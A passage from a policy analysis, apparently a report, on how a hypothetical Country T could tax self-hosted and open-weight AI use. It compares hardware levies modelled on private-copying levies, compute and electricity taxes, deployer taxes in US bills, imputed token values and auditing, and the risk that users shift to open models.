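| Buyer | Hardware | 20% hardware levy, per year | 10% levy on use, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamer who never runs a model | $1,000 | $50 | $0 |
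| Student who uses $20 worth of AI a year | $1,000 | $50 | $2 |
| Engineering firm that uses $50,000 worth | $40,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Bank that uses $20m worth | $12m | $600,000 | $2m |

A hardware tax comes closer than the download tax to charging the two businesses the right amount, but people who buy graphics cards for gaming also pay it, for harm they don't cause. If half of the $0.65bn is spent on machines that never run a downloaded model, the owners of those machines pay $65m of the $130m in tax.

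### Machines already in use

A levy on new hardware would not apply to machines already in use. If self-hosters and individuals in T replace a quarter of their machines each year, three-quarters of the machines in use after the first year will be untaxed. The untaxed share would probably be higher in practice, since buyers who expected a 20% charge would stock up beforehand and keep their old machines longer.

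The levy can discourage someone from buying a machine, but it can't affect how they use it afterwards, because further use adds no tax. The engineering firm pays $8,000 on its server and runs it for 40 hours a week. A call centre with the same server might run it for all 168 hours and pay the same $8,000. If the harm grows with use, the call centre does about four times as much, and the levy gives it no reason to cut back.

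Software improvements weaken the connection further. When developers find ways to get more tokens from a chip, or fit a more capable model onto it, owners of old machines benefit by downloading a new file. T could raise the rate on new chips each year to compensate, but this would give people more reason to keep the chips they have.

### A precedent from the age of cassettes

Governments faced a similar problem when people copied records onto blank cassettes at home, where nobody could see them or bill them for it. Many European countries responded by legalising copying for private use and charging a small levy on blank tapes, with the proceeds going to musicians and other rights holders. They later extended the levy to discs, memory cards and phones.

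EU law lets member states permit private copying if rights holders receive "fair compensation". CISAC's *Private Copying Global Study 2026* (2026) found an exception for private copying in 42 of the 44 countries in its European survey. CISAC represents the societies that collect royalties for authors, and it supports the levies. DIGITALEUROPE's *The case for copyright levies reform* (2024) presents the technology industry's case against them, objecting that buyers in 22 EU countries may pay a levy on devices whose main purpose isn't copying.

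France's private copying levy shows how officials can price an activity they cannot observe. Surveys measure how much people copy, and a commission of rights holders, manufacturers and consumer groups puts a value on that copying. It converts that value into an amount per gigabyte, which it uses to set charges by storage capacity, regardless of the device's price. *Compte rendu de la séance du 11 décembre 2025* (Commission copie privée, 2025) puts revenue at about €250m a year, three-quarters of it from smartphones.

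The levies brought in €1.06bn worldwide in 2024, according to CISAC, but the charge on each device is small. *Grille tarifaire de la redevance copie privée*, by the French member of parliament Latombe, gives the current maximum as €14 for a phone or tablet with more than 64 gigabytes of storage. Rights holders want to raise this to €24 for phones and €26 for tablets, and to add a charge of up to €30 on computers. Latombe objects that a fixed charge weighs most heavily on cheap and refurbished devices.

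T could use the same method for AI on personal devices. If a survey puts that use at $0.3bn a year, a 10% charge would come to $30m, or $3 each on 10 million new phones, tablets and computers. The French experience suggests that T could collect this without much trouble. But $3 on a phone wouldn't change how anyone uses it, so the charge would raise money without reducing risk.

### Who has to prove what?

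In *Padawan SL v Sociedad General de Autores y Editores de España (SGAE)* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union set the main limits on private copying levies. Padawan sold blank discs and MP3 players, and a Spanish collecting society wanted it to pay the levy on them. The court said that compensation must reflect the harm that private copying does to authors. Because private users are hard to identify and each does very little harm, a country may charge sellers instead, provided they can pass the cost on.

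When a private person buys the equipment, the law may presume that they use all of its functions, so nobody has to show that they copied anything. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS (2010), the usual defence of making people pay for copying they may never do is that this small injustice replaces the greater one of mass copying without payment. However, the court held that a country may not charge the levy indiscriminately, for example on equipment that never reaches private users and clearly serves other purposes.

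That left open what happens when a company buys a laptop and an employee copies a film onto it. In January 2026, the court ruled on a claim against bluechip, a German computer company, for machines it had sold to businesses. Wolters Kluwer's *Exemptions and compensation schemes for commercial users* explains that a country may presume some private copying on these machines too, but must offer an exemption or a refund that isn't too difficult to claim. A seller can qualify for an exemption by getting a written declaration from the business customer, if officials can check it.

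Many buyers who are legally entitled to a refund may not get one. Government inspectors found that French levy exemptions and refunds covered only about 7% of phones and 11% of tablets sold to business customers in 2021, according to a text from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Many buyers had given up or did not understand the procedure. Latombe, Berta and colleagues (2023), in *Proposition de loi modifiant les modalités de calcul et de décision*, date the same shares to 2019 and cite the inspectors' estimate that the collecting society kept €40–50m a year that it should have refunded to buyers. That is up to a fifth of what the levy raises.

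The French rights holders themselves think refunds would work badly for computers, because 40–50% of computers are for professional use. They want to exempt sales through business suppliers from the start, as Germany does.

Professional use is a reason to refund a copying levy, but T couldn't exempt a computer just because a company bought it, since businesses account for $1bn of the $1.3bn of AI use that T is trying to tax. To be exempt, the company would have to show that it runs no downloaded models on the machine. If gamers and other non-users in T paid $65m and recovered 11% of it, the refund rate for French business tablets, they would get back about $7m.

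### When the law names the wrong device

The United States tried a narrower levy in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which required makers and importers to pay 2% of the price of digital audio recorders and 3% of the price of blank digital audio media. The act's definitions left out ordinary computers. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that an early MP3 player, the Rio, also fell outside the law because it copied its music from a computer's hard drive. Most digital copying therefore escaped the levy within a few years. CISAC calls the remaining American scheme narrow and dated.

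European countries kept extending their lists of levied devices, but they too have struggled as copying moved to cloud storage and streaming services. The EU's court ruled that storing a private copy online counts as private copying, but it left countries free not to charge the storage companies. The Netherlands accounts for online copies by increasing its levy on devices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that cloud services owe no levy (heise online, *Cloud services do not have to pay copyright levy*). In April 2026 the EU's court also ruled that the private copying exception does not cover offline copies from streaming services (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

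A levy on a named list of AI accelerators could become outdated just as quickly. Even if T updated the list every year, it would still have to guess how people use each kind of device. A survey average is a reasonable guess for copying, because one person's copies do about as much harm as another's. It is a poor guide to AI risk if a few users do most of the damage, since someone who writes computer viruses on a home PC would pay the same few dollars as everyone else.

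### Charging for computing time

A tax on running the hardware would at least rise with use. Faivre and Cen compare taxes on tokens, on the computing time customers buy, and on the electricity and water data centres use. A token tax covers purchased AI services but misses most of the work of training models. A tax on computing time covers both training and inference, as long as the customer rents the hardware.

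Taxing the rent on machines would let T tax some of the AI use it now misses. Suppose firms in T run half of their $1bn of self-hosted AI on rented machines, and pay $250m for the machine time. A 10% levy on that rent would raise $25m. The border adjustment works here too, because a firm that rents a machine abroad receives an invoice. But the cloud company may not know what its customers are running, so T would have to either tax machine time used for weather forecasts and ordinary websites as well, or rely on customers to declare which hours were for AI.

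A firm that owns its server pays no rent, so it would owe nothing. Faivre and Cen suggest extending the tax to companies' use of their own data centres, and note that it would have to be a fixed sum per unit because such use has no price. T would need readings from each firm's machines, and an hour on a gaming card is worth far less than an hour on the latest accelerator.

### Charging for electricity

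Electricity use is already metered. The *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (Salinas, 2026) would apply the one-cent tax to any facility above one megawatt that mainly contains computing equipment. The bill has no exemption for companies that use a facility only for their own work, so a large bank's data centre would be taxed too. According to Capitol Releases, the tax would also cover power generated on site.

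The bank's five Kimi K3 clusters draw about 225 kilowatts in total, so they would fall below the one-megawatt threshold and escape the tax if they had their own building. Without the threshold, they would owe only $20,000 for running all year, on about 2 million kilowatt-hours, compared with the $2m that T's levy on use would charge. To collect $2m, T would have to charge about $1 per kilowatt-hour, perhaps ten times the price of the electricity. It could hardly charge that rate for the electricity used by the bank's payroll system, but the meter doesn't measure that electricity separately from the clusters'.

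Electricity taxes can raise a lot of money when they cover a whole industry. Third Way's *No Free Ride* projects that Virginia's taxes on data-centre electricity will bring in $600m a year. Electricity taxes suit harms that come from electricity use, such as strain on the local grid. But electricity use is a poor measure of the harm a model does, because using a model for fraud takes no more power than using it for honest work.

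### Charging for data-centre receipts

Senator Wyden's plan, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), is the most detailed attempt to tax computing that companies do for themselves. It would tax the gross receipts of American data-centre operators at a low single-digit rate. Since a company that runs its own AI service on its own machines has no separate receipts for the computing, the plan would estimate them by adding up part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, a year's rent, wages and electricity, and a normal profit. The company would pay tax on this total or its actual receipts, whichever was higher.

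For example, if the annual share of a data centre's equipment and building costs is $300m and its annual running costs are $200m, adding a 10% profit margin brings its deemed receipts to $550m. A 3% tax would be $16.5m, even if the operator sold no computing to anyone else.

This could be a way of valuing self-hosted AI in T, but the staff intend it only for very large companies. Their suggested thresholds are $25bn of data-centre assets for an operator, or $2bn of annual spending on data-centre services for a customer. They would also exclude a small in-house IT department that serves the company's own staff, provided the company doesn't sell AI or cloud services. The engineering firm would clearly be exempt. A large bank's data centre might not qualify as small, but without outside customers or deemed receipts, there would appear to be nothing to tax.

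The staff leave open how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers, but they would tax data centres in space on their services to Americans.

Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, argues that the tax could exceed an operator's profit. The tax ignores costs, so an operator with $100 of receipts and $98 of costs would make $2 but owe $3 at a rate of 3%.

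| Charge | On a server the engineering firm owns | On a machine the firm rents |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware levy | Once, when it buys the server | Through the cloud company's purchase |
| Tax on purchased computing time | None | On the rent |
| Wyden's tax on receipts | None | Through the operator |
| Salinas's electricity tax | None below one megawatt | Through the data centre, above one megawatt |

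### Is it a mistake to tax an input?

Many economists dislike all of these taxes because they fall on something that businesses use to make other things. In 1971, Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should raise revenue by taxing what people consume, not the goods that firms use in production. Albrecht applies this to computing, which is used in drug discovery, medical imaging and fraud detection. Albrecht also quotes the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who compare taxing computing to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

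Suppose a firm can do a job with $100 of computing or $105 of an engineer's time. A 10% tax raises the cost of computing to $110, so the firm uses the engineer. The job now takes $105 of resources instead of $100, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished product would have raised money without giving the firm a reason to choose the more expensive method.

But this argument is about raising revenue, while a risk tax is meant to correct for harm. If the $100 of computing also does $10 of expected harm to other people, the engineer is the cheaper choice once that harm is counted, and the tax prevents waste.

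Albrecht accepts the principle of taxing harm but argues that computing might benefit others enough to deserve a subsidy. Chip makers learn from each generation they produce, which can make later chips cheaper for everyone, and a new general-purpose technology lets other firms invent things its makers never thought of. Albrecht admits that Nvidia may keep most of the gains from its learning for itself, and is wary of anyone who justifies a tax or a subsidy with side effects they can't measure.

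The reply also supports taxing harm much better than taxing chips. A steel mill that finds a cleaner process pays less per tonne of steel under the EU's carbon charge. But the engineering firm could reduce a hardware levy only by buying fewer or cheaper chips, and using its chips more safely would not lower the levy.

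## Could the businesses that run the models be taxed?

The engineering firm decides how long its server runs, what work the model does and whether a person checks the results. A tax on deployers, the businesses and public bodies that put models to use, would therefore fall on those with the most control over everyday harm. A deployer in Country T also has an address, accounts and a tax number, while T may know nothing about someone who downloads a file. T's levy already works for deployers that sell access to a model. To tax the others, T would have to tax something that a company makes only for its own use.

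### Clouds that sell open models

T's 10% levy raises $120m a year from domestic clouds that host open models, because they charge customers to run the models even though the weights are free. *How much do tokens really cost?* (Wickham, 2026) lists 21 companies that were offering the open model Kimi K3 through OpenRouter in early November, including Amazon, Alibaba and Moonshot itself. Their prices for a typical mix of coding work ranged from $0.59 to $1.81 per million tokens. A customer in T who switches from one host to another still owes the levy, even if the new host is abroad.

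A percentage levy would collect very little on each of these tokens, though. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, a service similar to OpenRouter, in August but accounted for only 14% of estimated spending. A closed-model token cost about eight times as much as an open one, as it had on OpenRouter the year before. The levy on a closed-model token would therefore also be about eight times as high, but nobody has shown that the harm differs by that much.

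Companies also sell AI as part of other products. An accounting software company might run an open model on its own servers and charge $100 for a subscription that includes $5 worth of tokens. A 10% levy on the whole subscription would mostly tax ordinary software, but a levy on sales of model access would not cover the tokens. A competitor that buys the same tokens from a host would bear 50 cents of tax. To treat the two alike, T would have to charge the first company 50 cents for tokens it produced itself.

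### H.R. 10044 and the company that runs an open model

Among the American bills, H.R. 10044, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, comes closest to taxing the businesses that run the models. Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 6 August 2026, when it went to two committees.

*AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, by PRIA, a service that tracks legislation, summarizes a bill under which a company would pay the larger of two amounts each year. The first is 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processed. The second is 3% of what it received for AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies. Both rates would rise if unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, went above 5%. The bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses.

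A company that sells $100m of AI services, using tokens worth $60m, would owe $1.2m if the tax were calculated on tokens and $3m if it were calculated on revenue. It would pay the larger amount, $3m. The token calculation gives the larger amount only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the company's revenue, which could easily happen if the company gives most of its service away.

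A firm that runs a downloaded model for its own staff doesn't sell the tokens, so the second calculation would usually give zero. The first could still work, because tokens can have a market value even when they aren't sold. If T charged a 2% tax on the $1bn of tokens that its firms generate on models they host themselves, it would collect $20m.

The sponsors say they want to tax some of this use. According to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company deploying an open-weight model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. PRIA's summary instead describes the taxpayers as those who develop, sell access to or modify large models. Under that description, Airbnb might be taxed on its customised Qwen models, but the engineering firm would not be taxed on its unaltered download. The sponsors' version is closer to what T requires.

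Even so, their condition is hard to apply. The insurer that replaced its claims clerks with a downloaded model clearly meets it. If it uses $500,000 worth of tokens a year and saves $5m in wages, it owes $10,000, or 0.2% of the saving. A new insurer that never employed clerks has the same low costs, but it hasn't replaced anyone. Wamhoff and colleagues raise this problem with automation taxes in general, and give the example of a law firm that hires fewer junior staff after adopting AI but lays no one off.

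The engineering firm's case is even less clear. Its engineers now check drawings faster, and the firm may never know whether it would otherwise have hired another engineer. If the law counts any saving in staff time, the tax covers nearly every business use of AI. If it counts only layoffs that employers attribute to AI, employers will give other reasons for them. The firm's server may also spend part of the day on work that replaces staff and the rest on work nobody did before, and it isn't obvious whether the tax should apply to both.

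Wage savings are the wrong condition for a risk tax. A chemical company could endanger the whole neighbourhood by using a model to help control a plant, even if it saved nothing on wages. Country T would do better to tax a firm's use of the model regardless of its payroll.

### A $200m threshold and a free model

The share tax in U.S. Senator Sanders's proposed *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to companies whose AI businesses bring in more than $200m in a year. Those businesses include developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train.

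Publishing a large model's weights for free therefore counts as an AI business under the bill, but it brings in no receipts. A company could spend $500m training a model, give it away, earn $50m advising its users, and stay well below the threshold. A rule that combines the receipts of companies under common control would put some developers over the threshold. For example, a company with a large AI cloud business would exceed it even if its open model earned nothing.

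The bill doesn't tax a company for each use of a downloaded model. But it defines AI businesses to include any business whose activities relate to AI data centres, and a site can count as an AI data centre if a company uses it to run models "at scale". A lawyer could argue that this covers a large bank with its own AI servers. If the argument succeeded, the bank would owe half of its shares, however much it used the servers.

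### Taxing what people make for themselves

Governments have dealt with untaxed self-supply before. A bank usually can't deduct the VAT on what it buys, so if it buys $100,000 of stationery from a printer under a 20% VAT, it pays another $20,000 in tax. If the bank hires its own staff to do the printing, it pays no VAT on their wages. Until the early 2000s, Britain closed this gap by taxing banks and similar businesses as if they had sold the stationery to themselves.

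EU law still lets member states do something similar with services. If a business performs a service for itself, and could not have fully deducted the VAT had it bought that service from another business, a member state may tax the service at its open market value. It may do this only to prevent a distortion of competition, and only after consulting the EU's VAT Committee. This is close to what T needs, because it produces a taxable amount for a service that nobody sold.

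Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* cites one expert who would rather extend VAT to more digital services than adopt an AI tax. Extending VAT would not help with self-hosting unless it included a rule like this.

Electricity is another precedent. EU law treats a company that generates power for its own use as a distributor, so the company owes excise on what it consumes. Countries may exempt small producers if they tax the fuel instead. A meter on the generator makes the tax fairly easy to check. Wamhoff and colleagues point out that a US energy tax would need a way to cover power that data centres generate on site, because utilities don't monitor it.

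Governments have been more willing to exempt households. Britain required home brewers to hold a licence from 1880 until 1963, then let them brew for their own use without one. In the United States, a household with two adults can make up to 200 gallons of beer a year for its own use without paying federal excise tax, but spirits have no such exemption. T could similarly exempt AI on personal devices, as Mark Cuban proposes for his token tax.

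The American use tax is the best guide to how many people pay when they must report their own purchases. A resident who buys something from another state without paying sales tax owes use tax to their home state, at the same rate as its sales tax. Few households report it. Where state income tax returns include a line for it, usually only a few per cent of filers have entered anything. Businesses comply much more, partly because states audit them. Studies in Washington State have suggested that registered businesses fail to pay roughly a fifth to a quarter of the use tax they owe.

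States responded to the low household figures partly by having others collect the tax. In 2018, the US Supreme Court allowed them to require sellers with no physical presence in the state to collect it. T can't do the same for free weights, because there is no seller. But its large self-hosting firms are more like Washington's registered businesses than online shoppers, so they would probably pay most of what they owed.

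### Putting a price on a token nobody sold

Nobody pays a price for self-hosted use, so to tax it at 10%, T needs to assign it a value, called an imputed value. For a popular open model, T could base this value on what other companies charge to host it.

Wickham's estimates for Kimi K3 show how much the choice of price matters. Wickham calculates that an eight-chip server would cost about $23,000 a month, including borrowing to buy it, data-centre space and power, but not staff. At 75% of capacity, the server could process about 93 billion tokens a month, at a cost of roughly $0.25 per million.

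| Basis for valuing 93 billion tokens | Monthly value | 10% levy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the server | $23,000 | $2,300 |
| Lowest of the 21 hosts' prices ($0.59 per million) | $55,000 | $5,500 |
| Median of their prices ($0.97 per million) | $90,000 | $9,000 |
| Highest of their prices ($1.81 per million) | $168,000 | $16,800 |

Cost is the easiest of these to check, because the firm has receipts for the machine and its electricity. But the firm would then owe $2,300 on tokens that would typically carry $9,000 of tax if it bought them from a host. If the server is mostly idle, running at 10% of capacity, it produces tokens worth about $12,000 a month at the median price and still costs $23,000 to run, so the firm would owe almost twice as much under a tax on cost as under a tax on market value.

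The median price therefore seems the better choice. It treats self-hosted tokens most like bought ones, and a single host offering a very low price can't move it much. Norway similarly taxes oil at official "norm prices", so that a company can't cut its tax by selling cheaply to an affiliate.

The value also depends on the kind of token. Hosts charge much less for input that a model has recently processed, because they can reuse the earlier work. Wickham's typical mix has 20 input tokens for each output token and assumes that 95% of the input is reused. At Moonshot's posted prices, that mix costs $1.13 per million tokens. Without any reuse, it would cost $3.57. A simple token count would not reflect this difference, so firms would have to report new input, reused input and output separately.

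Some models have no hosted price. If a bank fine-tunes a model on its own records and never lets anyone else use it, T could use the published price of the original model. If the bank keeps running an old model that every host has dropped, T could use the published price of a current model of similar size. The charge would be less exact for these models, but the bank could still work it out in advance.

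### Counting the tokens

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for auditing a token tax. The tax would add a percentage to what AI providers bill for tokens, and would apply to use in the customer's country wherever the model runs. It is meant to replace revenue that governments lose if AI takes over people's work, rather than to price the risks of AI.

Irwin and colleagues' scheme relies on the cloud companies that own the machines. These companies already record how much computing their customers use and what type of work it is. The scheme would require them to keep token records as well, so that tax officials could compare an AI provider's tax return with the cloud company's figures.

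If an outside check of the token count fails, the cloud company would apply a standard rate based on the average number of tokens the model uses. Suppose a typical request to a model takes 5,000 tokens and a provider handles a million requests. If the provider reports only 1 billion tokens, it would pay tax on the expected 5 billion. Rates would differ by language, because the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than another. As a last resort, the provider would have to let auditors see how the model generated its output.

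Irwin and colleagues say that neither outside token checks nor standard rates work reliably yet, so an audit today would need access to the model's inner workings. A provider can understate its token count by splitting the same text into fewer tokens. It can also report a cheaper model than the one it ran, or leave out the hidden tokens a model generates while reasoning.

Another problem with a fixed tax per token, Wamhoff and colleagues note, is that AI companies define their own tokens, so the same prompt can produce different counts on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The bill announced in Sen. Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) instead puts a price on "computational processing" and defines a unit as 10 kilobytes of data, according to the tax columnist Leahey (2026).

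Kilobytes, unlike tokens, are the same for every company. But 10 kilobytes holds about 1,700 words of English, while a photo can easily take up 5 megabytes. If the bill counts the data that users send to a model, that photo would be 500 units and a long memo would be one. T's percentage of market value partly avoids both problems. If one model splits text into twice as many tokens as a similar rival, competition should push its price per token towards half the rival's.

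### A firm that keeps the only records

Irwin and colleagues treat self-hosting as a separate, unsolved problem. With a hosted model, the provider's figures, the cloud company's records and the customer's bill should all match. But when the engineering firm runs a model on its own server, it is both provider and customer, and the only record of use is on that machine.

If a firm rents its machines, T could ask the cloud company which chips the firm rented and for how many hours. These records would expose a firm that claimed to run no AI while renting a hundred accelerators, though they wouldn't give an exact number of tokens. The firm would need a chance to show that it used the accelerators for something else.

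For machines that firms own, Irwin and colleagues suggest research into a register of advanced chips. T's auditors could use such a register to spot implausibly low usage reports without reading any prompts. By Wickham's estimates, an eight-chip server can process about 124 billion tokens of Kimi K3 a month at full capacity. If its owner reports 1 billion, either the machine is idle more than 99% of the time or the owner is underreporting.

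T could go further and presume that each registered server runs at 75% of capacity. The firm would then owe $9,000 a month unless its logs showed less use, which would give it a reason to keep good records. T would need to update the standard rate often, though. In the late eighteenth century, Britain taxed distillers in the Scottish Lowlands by the size of their stills, assuming a certain number of batches. The distillers redesigned the stills to work many times faster and paid no tax on the extra whisky.

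Irwin and colleagues also propose research into hardware attestation, in which a protected part of a chip signs a record of what ran on it. If this worked, the record would be much harder to falsify than an ordinary log. But many older chips and gaming cards lack the necessary features. A register of advanced chips also wouldn't include the two gaming cards that could run the engineering firm's model.

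Even a perfect count wouldn't help T much if it adopted the rest of Irwin and colleagues' proposal. Like the economists who object to taxing inputs, they would tax only final consumption, and they would also exempt AI companies below a revenue threshold. The engineering firm's drawing checks are a business input, as is most of the $1bn that firms in T host themselves, so they would go untaxed. That leaves mainly the $0.3bn on personal devices, where nobody keeps records for the tax office. A risk tax should cover far more than that, since a mistake in a bridge design can hurt people whether the model's user was a business or a hobbyist.

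### How much of the $130m could T recover?

T could require large firms to report their self-hosted use once a year and pay 10% of its imputed value. The rule would cover models that a firm runs for staff in T, even if the server is at a foreign subsidiary. Otherwise, a bank could move its servers to an affiliate abroad, let its staff in T use them remotely and owe nothing. The related-company rule in H.R. 10044 deals with a similar problem.

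Small users would be exempt because checking them would cost too much. Suppose each firm spends $5,000 a year on keeping records and dealing with audits. The 2,000 large firms that account for $800m of self-hosted use would spend $10m on this and owe $80m in tax. The other $200m could come from 4,000 firms like the engineering firm, each with $50,000 of use. They would spend $20m on records and audits and owe $20m in tax.

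If T exempts those smaller firms and the large ones report 75% of what they should, the 10% levy applies to $600m and raises $60m. That reporting rate is roughly in line with the estimates for business use tax in Washington State.

| Self-run AI use in Country T | Yearly value at hosted prices | Levy if T could tax it all | Levy T collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms, reported | $600m | $60m | $60m |
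| Large firms, not reported | $200m | $20m | $0 |
| Small firms, exempt | $200m | $20m | $0 |
| Personal devices, exempt | $300m | $30m | $0 |
| Total | $1.3bn | $130m | $60m |

The $60m is 46% of the missing $130m and would bring T's total revenue to $930m. If large firms reported only half of their use, T would collect $40m, or 31% of what is missing. If they reported 90%, it would collect $72m, or 55%. Self-hosting is harder to observe than a delivery of office furniture, so a 75% reporting rate could be optimistic, at least until T can check firms' logs.

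An exemption also gives firms a reason to keep their recorded use below the threshold. With a threshold of $100,000 of use, a firm at $99,000 would owe nothing and one at $101,000 would owe $10,100. A company could split its AI work between subsidiaries to qualify for the exemption, so T would need to add their use together, as the Sanders bill does with receipts. T could remove the jump by exempting every firm's first $100,000, but this would cost about $15m of the $60m.

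The unreported use would probably be riskier than average, since criminals who run their own models won't file an AI return. T would therefore collect most of the tax from the firms that were easiest to regulate anyway. Those firms still do some harm through errors and carelessness, and the tax would rise as they used models more, unlike a charge on chips.

T could also vary the rate by how a firm uses its model, which it can't do when it taxes a download or a chip. For example, the engineering firm might pay 5% on drawings that an engineer checks before anyone builds from them and 15% on drawings that go out unchecked. This would encourage the firm to check more drawings, but also to claim checks it hadn't done. An engineer could approve a drawing without looking at it.

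## Would a levy push users towards open models and developers towards releasing them?

A levy might increase the amount of AI use that it can't reach. If providers raised their prices, hosted access would become more expensive while the cost of running a downloaded model stayed the same, so some customers might move to their own machines. The levy might also make selling access to closed models less profitable, which could lead some developers to publish their weights. Developers would lose most if providers didn't raise their prices, so the two effects can't both operate at full strength.

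### What Country T loses if customers move

Suppose providers pass the whole levy on to customers, and 5% of the $8.7bn of taxed use moves to self-hosting as a result. Untaxed use rises by $435m, from $1.3bn to $1.735bn, and T's revenue falls from $870m to about $830m. The 5% is invented, but the same calculation works for other shares.

| Share of taxed use that moves to self-hosting | Untaxed use afterwards | Levy T collects |
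|---|---|---|
| None | $1.3bn | $870m |
| 1% | $1.387bn | $861m |
| 5% | $1.735bn | $827m |
| 20% | $3.04bn | $696m |

T could afford to lose $43m a year. The effect on risk might matter more, because no host watches for misuse on a customer's own server. Suppose hosted use does $10 of expected harm per $100 of use, and the levy also leads customers to give up $261m of use altogether (3% of the taxed total). That avoids about $26m of harm. But if the $435m of use that moved to customers' own servers does $16 of harm per $100 there, it adds about $26m of harm, which offsets the reduction.

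### Who would switch to avoid 10%?

By the earlier rough calculation, running Kimi K3 privately costs a firm about $1m a year, so it saves money only for firms that would spend more than that on hosted models. The levy would lower that threshold to a pre-tax bill of about $910,000. A firm with a pre-tax bill of $950,000 would pay $1.045m and could save money by switching, but one with a bill of $500,000 would pay $550,000, little more than half the cost of self-hosting.

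Firms spending well above $1m already had a financial reason to move before the levy, so those that stayed presumably value something else, such as a better closed model or not having to run servers. The levy could still persuade some of them to move. A bank that spends $20m a year on hosted AI would save another $2m, enough to hire ten engineers at $200,000 each. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) similarly argues that fixed taxes per token would favour large firms because they can self-host and negotiate discounts.

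Few individuals would switch to open models to save 10%. Someone with a $20-a-month subscription would pay an extra $24 a year, which isn't enough to buy a graphics card. Someone who already owns a suitable card could save $240 a year by switching even without the levy.

A customer can also switch to an open model that someone else hosts, but the levy barely changes that choice. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) puts the price of a million output tokens at $50 for Anthropic's closed Fable 5 and $3.48 for DeepSeek's open V4 Pro. The levy raises these prices to $55 and $3.83, so Fable 5 still costs about 14 times as much, though the difference grows from $46.52 to $51.17. If a customer switches to V4 Pro because of that increase, T still taxes the DeepSeek tokens but collects far less on them.

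### What the price data show

Customers have already turned down much larger savings than 10%. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet accounted for less than 30% of the tokens used on OpenRouter. They conclude that customers care about differences that benchmarks don't measure.

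The lowest estimate of how much customers respond to price comes from Aubakirova and colleagues, who found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use. But they compared different models, and good models tend to be both expensive and popular, so the comparison probably hides much of the effect of price.

Demirer and colleagues used a better method for their own estimate. They compared companies that host the same model as their prices changed from day to day. A host that raised its price by 10% lost slightly more than 10% of its tokens. Many of the customers it lost could have gone to another host of the same model. T's levy would raise every host's price, so customers would have no reason to switch hosts, and this figure probably overstates how many would leave.

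The closest evidence on switching between open and closed models is a New York University student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), which analysed 27 weeks of OpenRouter data from August 2025 to February 2026. When one product's price rose by 10%, use of a typical rival of the same kind, open or closed, rose by about 1.3%, while use of a typical rival of the other kind rose by less than 0.1%. If ten closed products became 10% more expensive at once, use of a typical open one would rise by less than 1% in total.

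This estimate has a serious weakness. Developers rarely change a model's price after launch, so Lisk had to group models into broader products, such as one company's cheaper models. A product's average price can therefore change just because customers switch between the models in it. Lisk also had to assume how much demand lies outside OpenRouter. In the main estimate, a 10% price rise reduces a product's use by about 8%, but assuming a smaller outside market raises this to 11%.

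Self-hosting is part of that outside market, along with direct subscriptions and not using AI at all, so Lisk's data can't show how many customers would choose it. No study appears to measure this. But customers seem to move little between open and closed models even on a platform where switching is easy, so a 10% price rise seems unlikely to quickly move 5% of all taxed use to machines that customers have to buy and maintain. A 5% shift looks more plausible over several years, as hardware gets cheaper and open models improve.

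### Friedman and Luckey's objection

Critics of Mark Cuban's token tax worried more about customers going abroad. According to The AI Daily Brief, David Friedman argued on Substack that taxing American providers would in effect subsidise foreign ones, because companies would send their requests overseas to avoid the tax. Digital Today reported that Palmer Luckey called the proposal "just a tax on U.S. companies" that would make foreign models more attractive.

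Friedman is right about a tax that only domestic providers pay, but T's border adjustment removes the saving from going abroad. Irwin and colleagues would get the same result by charging their token tax at the point of sale.

Luckey's version is broader because a foreign model can reach T without a foreign provider. The border adjustment has no effect when the engineering firm downloads DeepSeek's model. But the firm could avoid the levy equally easily with an open model from T, so the tax favours open models in general. It favours foreign developers mainly because they publish many of the best open models.

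His objection is stronger against Cuban's own plan than against T's levy. Cuban would exempt open-source models, so customers could avoid the tax, without needing their own hardware, by renting a Chinese open model instead of an American closed one.

Friedman also pointed out that token prices have been falling very fast. A fixed charge per token, unlike T's percentage levy, would therefore make up a larger share of the price every year, and customers would have more reason to avoid it.

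### The June 2026 order against Fable 5

A recent shutdown tested customers' loyalty to closed models, though it involved no tax. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US order on foreign users led the company to switch off Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported Fable 5's return the next day.

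Interest in open models reportedly grew in the meantime. Fortune (2026) found that many more American companies were talking about them, and that customers, especially in Europe, had learned from the order that they needed alternatives. One startup founder told AFP that losing Fable 5 was "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an option, according to eNCA's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. Palazzolo's *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown* includes similar accounts from developers who had built apps on the model. Both articles also mention the rising cost of closed models.

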